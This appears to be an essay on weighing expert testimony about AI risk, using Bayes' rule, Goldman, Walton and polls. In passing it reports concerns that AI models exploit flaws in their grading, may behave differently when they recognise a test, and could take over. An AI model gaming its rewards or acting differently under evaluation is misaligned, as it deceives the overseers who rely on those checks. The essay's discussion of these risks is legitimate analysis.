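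*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists earlier predictions by Yudkowsky that Garfinkel considers dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected powerful nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) to arrive by 2010 and by default to destroy humanity. In 2001, he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined that a few programmers with a modest computer might create a "brain in a box in a basement" that would quickly improve itself. Since then, AI companies have made progress largely by using enormous amounts of computing power and data.

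Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said a complete list would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments and take the risk very seriously, but give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other clever people who had spent a long time on the subject.

Critics replied that it was unfair to use views Yudkowsky had held at 20 and had long ago disowned. The 2001 forecast had also come with a warning that it was only a guess. Some of the critics still thought he was right about sudden progress, so they did not count the 2008 debate against him. Their best objection was that anyone who makes bold claims on a new subject will get some wrong, so a cautious colleague can keep a clean record by never predicting anything, and may have contributed nothing. Yudkowsky saw that AI could become a serious danger earlier than many better-calibrated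 people did.

Garfinkel later conceded that he had not really explained how to weigh Yudkowsky's pioneering work against the failed predictions. But he maintained that someone can be unusually good at having important ideas without being unusually good at judging how likely they are to be true, which answers much of the criticism. The first person to take a theory seriously may even be a poor judge of its likelihood because they are attached to it.

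Like Parnas and Good, Yudkowsky made his clearest mistakes in predicting what people would invent and when. A reader could reasonably use his work to learn which dangers to look for and rely on other sources for how likely they are, though there may be no reliable source for that.

Other people can apply Garfinkel's method to anyone who has made public predictions with dates, including defence executives. As with the defence scientists, a fair test would list all the predictions before checking any of them.

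### Hinton, Christiano and Ng

The most distinguished AI researchers disagree with one another about AI risk, so eminence doesn't settle who judges it well. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

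Two months earlier Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, had called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng blamed the industry for stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Ng had told a US Senate forum in 2023 that AI had about a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century. At the other extreme, Yampolskiy has put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent.

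All three men in the 2026 dispute can build AI systems, so none of them is an outsider to the technology. Christiano has the most direct experience of alignment, and his reason involves a mechanism that other researchers can look for in models. Ng's reported reason, which concerns motives, would explain why companies might exaggerate the danger, but the danger could be real even if they do. Constantin also found that the wave of warnings in September looked more like people imitating each other than a coordinated campaign.

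Ng's doubts about extinction risk are easier to defend than his estimate of one in 10 million. Suppose he allowed a 1 per cent chance that Hinton and Christiano understand the problem better than he does, and that the risk of extinction would be only 1 per cent if they did. The overall risk would then be at least one in 10,000, a thousand times his estimate. To keep his estimate, he has to be almost certain that they are badly wrong. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 per cent similarly requires him to be almost certain that Ng is wrong.

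The form of the question may also explain part of the gap between such figures. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as "one in X" odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages, according to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One of the institute's staff thought experts would be less affected because most had already formed a view. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as large would change experts' estimates by a factor of a thousand.

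Unlike most statements about AI and extinction, Christiano's warning has a date, so it can be checked at the end of 2029. If AI has not taken over by then, how much that counts against him will depend on what he meant by "high", and the reported remark does not include a number.

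## How much a statement should change a listener's mind

Hinton, Christiano and Ng cannot all be right about extinction, and none of them has a record that settles whom to trust. Most statements deserve a response between full belief and dismissal, whether they come from a Nobel laureate, a retired general or the founder of a weapons company. Probability theory has a rule for working out how much a statement should change a listener's mind.

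### Odds before and after

Bayes' rule, which carries the name of an eighteenth-century English clergyman, is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat it as a measure of how informative a piece of evidence is. A ratio above 1 should make the listener more confident in the claim, and a ratio below 1 less confident. A ratio of 1 should leave the listener's confidence unchanged, because the speaker was equally likely to make the statement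 whether the claim was true or false.

The numbers in this example are invented. A listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger from AI is real. A vendor of military AI then says there is nothing to fear. Because the vendor has products to sell, it would say this with probability 0.7 even if the danger were real, compared with 0.9 if the danger were not real. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, so the listener's estimate falls from 10 per cent to about 8.

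Counting cases gives the same answer. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous. Vendors say that 70 of the dangerous ones and 810 of the 900 harmless ones are safe. Of the 880 technologies that vendors call safe, 70 are dangerous, or about 8 per cent.

Now suppose the warning comes from someone whose interests it harms, such as an executive who will lose sales. This person would give the warning with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the listener's odds that the danger is real rise from 1:9 to 6:9, or from a probability of 10 per cent to 40 per cent.

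The rule can lower an estimate of danger as well as raise it. A campaigner who raises money by warning of disaster might give a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.7 if it were not, so the warning would raise an estimate of 10 per cent only to 12.5 per cent. If the same campaigner said the danger was exaggerated, with probability 0.05 if it were real and 0.3 if it were not, the estimate would fall from 10 per cent to below 2 per cent.

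Two listeners can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine their starting probabilities. After the executive's warning, a listener who began at 1 per cent should be at about 6 per cent, and one who began at 50 per cent should be at about 86 per cent.

### Knowledge, honesty and bias

In *The appeal to expert opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) built a Bayesian model with separate variables for a speaker's expertise and trustworthiness. A general, for example, may know a great deal but be evasive, or be candid but know very little. In two experiments, people's ratings of how convincing a claim was when an expert supported it were broadly consistent with the model's predictions.

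In *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, Madsen and Pilditch (2018) describe expertise as the ability to give accurate information and trustworthiness as the intention to do so. They use probabilities that earlier researchers obtained from American voters. The table shows those probabilities and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a listener should think a danger is after a speaker says it is real, if the listener initially gave it a 10 per cent chance.

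| Speaker | Says it if true | Says it if false | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy expert | 0.80 | 0.22 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Trustworthy non-expert | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 13% |
| Untrustworthy expert | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 6% |
| Untrustworthy non-expert | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 3% |

The last row is odd because someone who lies about a subject they know nothing about should be right about as often as a coin flip, since the lie only reverses a guess. The voters seem to have treated an ignorant liar as a reliable guide to what is false. Listeners who doubt both a speaker's knowledge and honesty may make the same mistake.

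Usually the listener is unsure about both the speaker's expertise and the speaker's trustworthiness. Using the voters' numbers, a warning from someone who is 90 per cent likely to be an expert but only 50 per cent likely to be trustworthy moves the listener from 10 per cent to 13 per cent. If the speaker is instead 50 per cent likely to be an expert and 90 per cent likely to be trustworthy, the warning moves the listener to 17 per cent, so on these figures a reputation for honesty makes a speaker more persuasive than a famous title does.

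Dishonesty is a poor description of many interested speakers, though. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) gives the example of a politician who keeps defending their party's disastrous policies. The politician will also praise the party's next policy if it succeeds, whereas a listener who had concluded that the politician was a liar or a fool should expect them to condemn it. The politician says whatever suits the party, whether or not it is true, and may sincerely believe it. The paper therefore treats bias as separate from expertise, with its own strength and direction. If the bias is total, what the speaker says depends only on which side it helps, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

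The invented vendor fits this model exactly. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the vendor calls the technology safe because that suits the business, and that otherwise the vendor speaks impartially and is right three times in four. The vendor will then call the technology safe with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 if it is safe, and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 if it is dangerous. A warning from the vendor is therefore three times as likely if the technology is dangerous (0.3) as if it is safe (0.1), and should raise the listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 10 per cent to 25.

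In their first study, Young and de‐Wit asked 145 British participants what a character should believe after hearing about a government policy from, for example, a construction worker or the head of a policy institute. The average answers were close to the model's predictions, differing by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policies and the country were fictional, so the study cannot show whether people judge bias fairly on subjects they care about, such as AI.

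An official may also hint at secret evidence. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the official reports such evidence faithfully, and that otherwise the official's word is no better than a coin toss. Even if the evidence is conclusive, the likelihood ratio is only (0.6 + 0.2) / 0.2 = 4, so the warning can raise a listener's estimate from 10 per cent to at most 31 per cent. Hahn and colleagues make the general point that strengthening the evidence from a partly reliable source eventually stops making a difference, because doubts about the source remain.

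They also tested whether people combine a source and its evidence in this way by giving 97 sixth-form students claims, such as that a new drug was safe. Each claim was backed by either one experiment or fifty, reported in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Students found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and *Science* more convincing than the email. Fifty experiments reported in *Science* were more convincing than the two separate effects would suggest, because a good source adds weight to good evidence but can do little for weak evidence.

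### Five signs for the non-expert

Listeners need a way to estimate how much a speaker knows. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that non-experts can use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, other experts' ratings of them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

An expert's arguments are of limited help to a listener, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. But if one expert answers every objection and the other never does, a listener can still take that as some evidence about who knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are a poor substitute for such answers, since people can coach a witness to sound fluent. The September dispute offered little evidence of how well each side could answer objections,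 because the speakers mostly responded to each other through reporters.

A credential reflects the judgement of the people who awarded it, and covers only what they examined. Shanahan's appointment to run the Joint AI Center shows that his superiors thought he could run it, but they presumably did not test his views on superintelligence. Whole professions can also overrate themselves. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had much less expertise than their impressive credentials suggested.

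Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a non-expert can get. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. People who keep getting such answers right must have some special knowledge, even if nobody else understands it, and they can plausibly pass it on to those they train. A defence figure may have a record like this on whether weapons work, and an alignment researcher may have one on how models behave in tests, but neither has one on extinction.

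*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that non-experts cannot reliably rate experts. That is a good reason to keep the resulting likelihood ratios modest, but it would justify ignoring experts only if the listener had something better to rely on.

### Ten voices or one

Ten vendors' reassurances should move a listener more than one vendor's only if the vendors did not all get their opinion from the same source. If all ten reached their opinions independently, the listener should multiply the odds by 0.78 ten times, which lowers the estimate from 10 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, the listener has only one piece of evidence, and the estimate should fall only to 8 per cent.

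Whether statements are independent matters most when speakers disagree. A listener who hears both the executive's warning and the ten reassurances ends up at about 5 per cent if the reassurances are independent, and at about 34 per cent if they all come from one source. The warning outweighs the reassurances only in the second case.

Goldman uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if the guru is usually right. This is still true if the followers sometimes think for themselves, as long as they are equally likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right and when the guru is wrong. The listener needs to know whether the second speaker would have noticed if the first had made a mistake.

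Goldman describes two ways a second speaker might notice that the first is wrong. One is to reach the conclusion by a separate route, like a second eyewitness or a laboratory that runs its own experiment. The other is to hear the first speaker's reasons, look for objections the first speaker missed, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. A researcher who read Coxon's thread and reposted it has done neither. Hubinger has studied the problem himself, so his agreement with Coxon adds some evidence, though the two worked for the same company and probably absorbed some of the same ideas there.

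A smaller group can therefore provide better evidence than a larger one. Goldman says he would not advise a non-expert to side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders. Defence executives who sell to the same customers and speak at the same conferences may likewise provide less independent evidence than their numbers suggest, and so may AI safety researchers who entered the field through the same reading lists.

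### Six questions to ask

In a live interview nobody has time to multiply odds. Douglas Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, recommends questioning experts instead of deciding whether to trust them. Walton, who studied how people argue, thought that an expert's word gives a listener a reason to accept a claim provisionally, and that the reason lapses if certain questions go unanswered:

- How credible is this person as an expert?
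- Is the person an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?
- What exactly did the person say that implies the claim?
- Is the person reliable?
- Is the claim consistent with what other experts say?
- Does the person's statement rest on evidence?

Walton adds further questions about whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious.

Luckey's reassurance about extinction does poorly on the second question, because his expertise is in weapons and hardware, and on the fifth, because many experts disagree with him. Hubinger does better on the second question, but many experts disagree with him too. A reader who asked the third question would have noticed that an article had turned Hiatt's remark about shooting down drones into a reply to Coxon. Shanahan's view that current language models have no place in autonomous weapons does well on most of the questions.

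It is less clear who bears the burden of proof. Walton divides it between the person who relies on the expert and the person who questions the expert. The person who relies on the expert has to answer some of the questions, while others count against the expert only if the questioner produces evidence. This keeps people from discrediting any expert just by asking "Is this person biased?", without letting experts use their titles to avoid scrutiny.

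Some philosophers would give experts less credit from the start. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts have much the same mental biases as everyone else and that their judgements on uncertain matters are not much better than chance. Walton quotes a book in which David Freedman says that about two-thirds of the findings in leading medical journals are wrong.

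But a source that is usually wrong can still be informative. If only one in 20 medical hypotheses is true before testing, and one in three published ones is true, then publication has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. It multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by that amount, even though most published hypotheses are false. Mizrahi's objection is strongest in fields where experts get little feedback, such as long-range forecasting about AI, whatever the forecaster's profession.

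### Interests on every side

Goldman gives an example of how money can influence expert opinion. Researchers compared published reports on new cancer drugs and found that 38 per cent of those paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies.

Suppose, for illustration, that both groups studied equally good drugs, that the non-profit reports were all correct, and that the companies never criticised a good drug. A company report without an unfavourable conclusion would then lower the chance that a drug deserved one only from 38 per cent to 35. An unfavourable company report would be conclusive. (The real gap may be partly innocent, because companies may pay for studies of the drugs they think most promising.)

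The same reasoning applies to everyone with a stake in the argument about AI. The listener can ask what each speaker would probably have said anyway.

| Speaker | Likely to say anyway | More informative |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractor | AI is under control, and enemies or rival products are the danger | A warning about something the company itself sells |
| Official in a dispute with a supplier | The supplier and its staff are wrong | Agreement with the supplier's staff |
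| AI company | Its models are powerful and it is the responsible developer | Details of a serious fault in its own model |
| Campaigner | The danger is grave and urgent | An admission that some danger is smaller than the campaigner had claimed |

Saltsman heads a defence company, but his warning about AI concerns competitors' products, so it is not testimony against interest and deserves far less than the factor of six in the invented example. Michael's dismissal of Coxon's fears is also close to what one would expect from an official whose department was in a dispute with Anthropic.

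It is hard to tell whether AI companies gain or lose by warning about their own technology. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asks why three billionaire chief executives would all say that their own technology might be too dangerous. She suggests that such warnings may attract investment and that they distract from data centres and military uses of AI as public opposition to AI grows. But she also notes that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which weakens the investment explanation. A listener who cannot tell whether a warning helps or hurts the company should not treat it as a confession or an advertisement. The interests of individual employees can be easier to judge. Coxon, for example, left before his Anthropic shares vested, so his warning came at a financial cost.

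Campaigners have interests too, even when little money is involved. People who have spent 20 years warning of a catastrophe would find it painful to conclude they were wrong. Goldman points out that a whole research community can share such a bias, for example by exaggerating the strength of its findings to win funding, and that outsiders will struggle to notice because every expert they consult has it. Researchers on AI safety and military AI both need others to believe that their subject is urgent.

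### What a motive cannot show

Logic textbooks traditionally called it a fallacy to attack the speaker instead of the argument, or to rely on the speaker's authority. According to *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, scholars increasingly accept that both moves can be reasonable, because facts about a source are often evidence. They are evidence only about how far to trust the speaker, not about the subject being discussed.

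Walton explains the difference with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, so an observer concludes that it is red. Then the observer learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Pollock calls the fact about the light an undercutter, because it breaks the link between a reason and a conclusion. A rebutter is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as a daylight photograph in which the object looks white.

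A speaker's motive can weaken a statement as evidence without being evidence that the statement is false. If Sankar is right that AI companies use warnings of doom to raise money, those warnings are weaker evidence, and the probability of extinction depends on the evidence that remains. If Luckey says AI is safe because he sells it, his assurance is no longer a reason for calm, but listeners have no new reason to fear AI.

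A financial motive for giving a warning moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. People who sell smoke alarms, for example, warn about fire whether or not the house is about to burn. Suppose a listener went from 10 per cent to 40 after a warning and then learned that the speaker had made a fortune from it. The listener should go back towards 10 per cent, but not below. Going below would be justified only if the speaker gave such warnings more often when they were false than when they were true, and greed alone does not have that effect.

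A speaker's motive is less reason to discount an argument than to discount a bare assertion, because a listener can check the argument. Luckey said that AI companies have too strong a profit motive to let the technology go wrong. A listener can compare that claim with the record of other profitable and dangerous industries, and the result will be the same whether or not the speaker has something to sell.

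### The generals on the book jacket

In 2025, readers of LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, argued about what the endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proved. One reader objected that they were filtered evidence, because MIRI had used its connections to approach well-known people and then printed the favourable replies. The reader thought such a list had no value as evidence unless MIRI had sent the book to sceptics.

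Another reader answered that people rely on filtered evidence all the time. Employers learn something from calling a job applicant's referees, even though the applicant chose them. The first reader accepted that "no value" was too strong but thought the comparison failed. A publisher can approach almost anyone, while an applicant has only a few former managers to choose from. Those managers have also watched the applicant work, whereas most of the people a publisher approaches are not especially well placed to know whether the book is right.

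How much a book's endorsements should change a reader's mind depends heavily on how many people were approached, which the book jacket doesn't show. Suppose that each person who receives the book would endorse it with probability 0.3 if its case is strong and 0.1 if its case is weak, and that they decide independently. Five endorsements from ten people then have a likelihood ratio of about 69 in favour of a strong case. Five endorsements from 30 people have a ratio of about 0.45, which makes a strong case less likely than before.

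A MIRI staff member wrote that MIRI had not sent the book to very many people and had mostly chosen people whose support would be useful, without knowing whether they would like it. The staff member would have expected Shanahan, Spaulding, the economist Ben Bernanke and the security expert Bruce Schneier to disagree with the book. MIRI had received few negative reactions, but some people never replied, and a few of those may have read the book and disliked it. The filter was therefore weaker than the first reader feared, although nobody published the full count.

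Support from sceptics is informative, like a warning against the speaker's own interest, because they would have been unlikely to give it if the book were foolish. Several people in the discussion counted Shanahan and Schneier among these sceptics. But a listener has to check which claims they support. Shanahan praised the book's proposals and doubted its prediction, so his endorsement is good evidence that a serious person can take the book seriously, but mild evidence against the claim that AI will kill everyone.

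Another reader said the endorsements showed "extremely little" about whether the book was correct but a good deal about what prominent people would now say in public, since others in AI safety had tried for years to get such support and failed. Someone else thought the endorsements should matter most to newcomers, who see the title and wonder whether the authors are cranks. That seems right, because a general's endorsement can reasonably persuade someone to open the book, but once they are reading it, its arguments are better evidence than the endorsement.

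### When an argument replaces its author

Long before he wrote the book, Yudkowsky argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that once a listener fully understands an argument, the standing of the person who made it hardly matters. If a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a surprising claim about rocks, it is sensible to believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

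His explanation is about causes. When a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and the evidence leads experts to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that evidence exists. A listener who already has the evidence doesn't need the sign. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that sometimes runs at night. Learning that it is night makes it more likely that the pavement is slippery, but someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from the time of day. In symbols,

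P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument).

A listener should therefore not count the same evidence twice. Someone who has fully understood Hubinger's reasons and found them convincing should not become more worried because Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic. Similarly, someone who has found a real flaw in an argument need not take it more seriously because a three-star general accepts it.

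Yudkowsky himself limits the claim. A better authority is more likely to know about opposing evidence, and a listener cannot check for evidence that nobody has mentioned. Judging how strongly one step of an argument supports the next may also take decades of experience. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and he settled that question by checking the algebra.

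The economist Robin Hanson objected that experts seldom set out a full technical case for people who can follow it, and that what they do set out is often only a small part of what convinced them. Another reader pointed out that people are bad at judging whether they know enough to follow a technical argument. Someone who feels they understand the case for or against extinction from AI after one podcast may have understood only the part the podcast had time to cover.

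Most listeners can check some steps of an expert's argument but not others. A reader in 1985 could check Parnas's arithmetic about untestable software but had to take his judgement of the missile shield partly on trust. Arguments about AI are similar. Anyone can see that a system able to recognise a test might behave differently during one, but judging whether today's training methods produce systems that would do so requires having examined the models. Listeners who have not examined them must still decide how much to trust the people who have.

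## How the public, the press and governments choose whom to believe

Bayes' rule describes how a careful listener would use a speaker's expertise to weigh their opinion. Real audiences sometimes hear the opinion first and then decide whether the speaker is an expert.

### One scientist, two verdicts

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) studied why people still disagree about facts on which most scientists agree. They surveyed about 1,500 American adults and measured each person's outlook on two scales, from hierarchy to equality and from individualism to community. Participants then read about an invented scientist with a doctorate from one famous university, a professorship at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences, followed by a short extract from his book. Some participants, chosen at random, read that climate change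 was an established danger, while the others read that the evidence was still unsettled. The scientist's photograph and career were the same in both versions.

Kahan and colleagues found that when a scientist warned about climate change, people who favoured hierarchy and individualism were more than 70 percentage points less likely than people who favoured equality and community to accept him as a knowledgeable, credible expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, those who favoured equality and community were the less likely to accept him, by more than 50 points. The gaps were about 60 points for a criminologist writing on concealed handguns and 20 to 30 for an engineer writing on nuclear waste. These estimates are for people with fairly pronounced outlooks, so someone in the middle would have reacted less.

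It may be partly reasonable for people to judge a speaker's expertise by whether they agree with him. Suppose a listener is 90 per cent sure that people will keep control of AI, and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an unfamiliar general is an expert on the question. Suppose also that experts are right 80 per cent of the time and everyone else is right half the time. If the general says people will lose control, the listener should lower the chance that he is an expert from 70 per cent to 55. A second listener, who also started at 70 per cent but was 90 per cent sure that people will lose control, should raise it to 78.

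However, the first listener should also raise her estimate of the chance of losing control, from 10 per cent to 21. It would be a mistake to trust the general less for disagreeing with her without changing her own opinion too, because someone who always does that can never learn from an expert she disagrees with.

To show the same effect for AI, researchers would need to have one speaker, such as a retired general who had run an AI programme, give a warning in half the interviews and a reassurance in the other half. They would also need to measure participants' views beforehand and ask them whether the general was an expert. Kahan's invented scientists all wrote about their own fields, so his experiment doesn't show whether audiences notice when an expert speaks outside their field. A second version could test this by also varying the subject, with the general discussing autonomous weapons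 for some participants and human extinction for others.

The effect also depends on something dividing the audience, and Americans are not divided by party over AI risk as they are over climate change. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.7 per cent of Democrats and 47.0 per cent of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society in October 2025. Age made more difference than party, with 57 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 holding this view, compared with 44 per cent of those over 64. In 2026, Gallup found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier.

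Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on whom they trust. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By summer 2026 the figure had fallen to 44 per cent for Democrats and risen to 56 per cent for Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) described a similar split over the reputations of AI companies, which the two parties had viewed alike in 2024. Yet majorities of both parties told the Rutgers researchers that they wanted strict regulation. An experiment like Kahan's might therefore find that party affects whom people believe when the speaker works for Anthropic or the Pentagon, but has little effect when the speaker is a stranger talking about extinction.

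### Whom people say they trust

The best comparison between AI researchers and the public is old, with data from 2018 and 2019. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people in autumn 2019 who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked how much the researchers trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in a 2018 survey, one of the public's highest ratings. The researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, rating it 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06.

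Neither the AI researchers nor the public were rating anyone's knowledge. An AI researcher who thinks the armed forces will use AI badly may still believe a colonel's account of how a targeting system failed, and a citizen who admires the armed forces has no particular reason to accept a general's forecast about superintelligence. The survey also predates the widespread use of chatbots, and only 17 per cent of the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted replied.

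In more recent polls, Americans trusted scientists most on AI, with everyone else some way behind. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, pollsters asked 1,976 adults whom they most trusted on decisions about AI. Twenty-two per cent chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14 per cent chose the military, 14 per cent chose AI companies, and a quarter were not sure, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that in May, 54 per cent trusted independent scientists at least somewhat to make decisions about AI, while 34 per cent did not trust the heads of AI companies at all. Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia helped sponsor the gala where the network presented that poll, so the network had no obvious motive to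 make AI executives look bad.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) came closest to asking about expertise. The poll surveyed 2,000 adults on whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. University AI researchers ranked first, followed by international bodies, researchers at non-profit organisations and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody, including about one in three of those who had never used AI.

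University researchers have less to sell than Luckey or Hubinger's employer, so they are a sensible choice for avoiding conflicts of interest. But they may not know much about AI risk. Many of the AI researchers in Field's survey did not know basic terms from research on the subject. People who answer "a scientist" may be picturing someone who studies AI risk, when the scientist a broadcaster finds at short notice might work on speech recognition.

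Trust also depends on the decision at stake. Very few people in these polls have much faith in AI executives, but in March 2026, 44 per cent of Americans preferred to let AI companies restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25 per cent preferred to let the military use them as it liked (YouGov 2026). This may reflect a wish for each side to check the other more than trust in either.

People's ideas about civilian AI affect how they see military AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. These ranged from decision support without lethal force to weapons that kill without human control. The belief that AI is beneficial in general was the best predictor of support for its military use, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. Moral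 opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous killing, which was the least popular use in every country.

Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose military AI, but these people supported it slightly more than others did. Perhaps they think that if a technology is dangerous, their own side should have it. The survey measured associations at a single time, so it can't show whether that is the reason. The results suggest that many people apply their opinions about chatbots to weapons without much specific knowledge of either. Such people are unlikely to object when a general applies opinions about weapons to superintelligence.

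Using AI more would not necessarily make audiences better judges. In the Rutgers survey, 82 per cent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of all adults. But daily users averaged 49 per cent correct on 12 factual statements, compared with 48 per cent for the whole sample.

### Does the messenger matter?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly attributed the same warning about AI catastrophe to a general, an executive or a safety researcher and measured who was most persuasive. Claims that the public will listen to a soldier but not to a programmer are therefore guesses. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and were surprised to find artificial general intelligence almost absent from them. Only about one in eight of the studies was a survey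 experiment.

The nearest thing to a test is a set of focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August. In the first, participants heard that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible.

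If that result holds up, hearing about an incident persuades people who aren't persuaded by an executive's word. But the groups were small, nobody assigned scripts at random, and the writers changed other arguments between rounds. The script was also meant to build support for safety rules, so a vivid story counted as a success whether or not it made listeners' beliefs more accurate. The break-in is much better evidence on whether AI agents can do unexpected harm than on whether they could kill everyone.

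Other studies compared messages or audiences. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested themes with 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children moved people most, while existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. After the talk, newcomers to the subject gave higher estimates of the risk, while self-described experts did not change theirs. The newcomers may have learned something or may have been easier to impress, and a study of one event with no comparison group cannot show which. People who go to a talk on extinction are also not typical of the public.

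### Who gets quoted

Journalists decide which experts the public hears. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute, examined how six British news outlets covered AI. About a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities, and most articles were about products or company announcements. The study predates ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for the extinction dispute of 2026. Such a count would need to record each speaker's job, the claim they commented on, and whether the job was relevant to the claim.

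There are ordinary reasons why the people quoted on AI risk may not be those best qualified to judge it. A reporter with two hours to find a reply to Coxon needs someone well known and available. A defence executive with a press office, or an official already speaking at a conference, is easier to reach than a researcher who needs an employer's permission. Luckey and Michael were both in front of reporters for other reasons when they commented on extinction. Editors also like contrast, and a company founder who says "nonsense" contrasts more sharply with Coxon than a scientist who puts the risk at 2 per cent.

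If reporters look for an expert who disagrees with the latest warning about AI, readers can't tell from the article how common scepticism is among experts. The reporters would have quoted a sceptic whether one expert in two was sceptical or one in 50.

### "Doomer", "cult" and "fantasy"

A label can make a speaker seem unreliable without anyone examining the speaker's claim. The most common label in this dispute is "doomer", which identifies people by their conclusion. A listener who hears Hubinger called a doomer learns only that his estimate of the risk is high, which the listener already knew. The word also covers both an estimate just above 10 per cent and Yampolskiy's 99 per cent.

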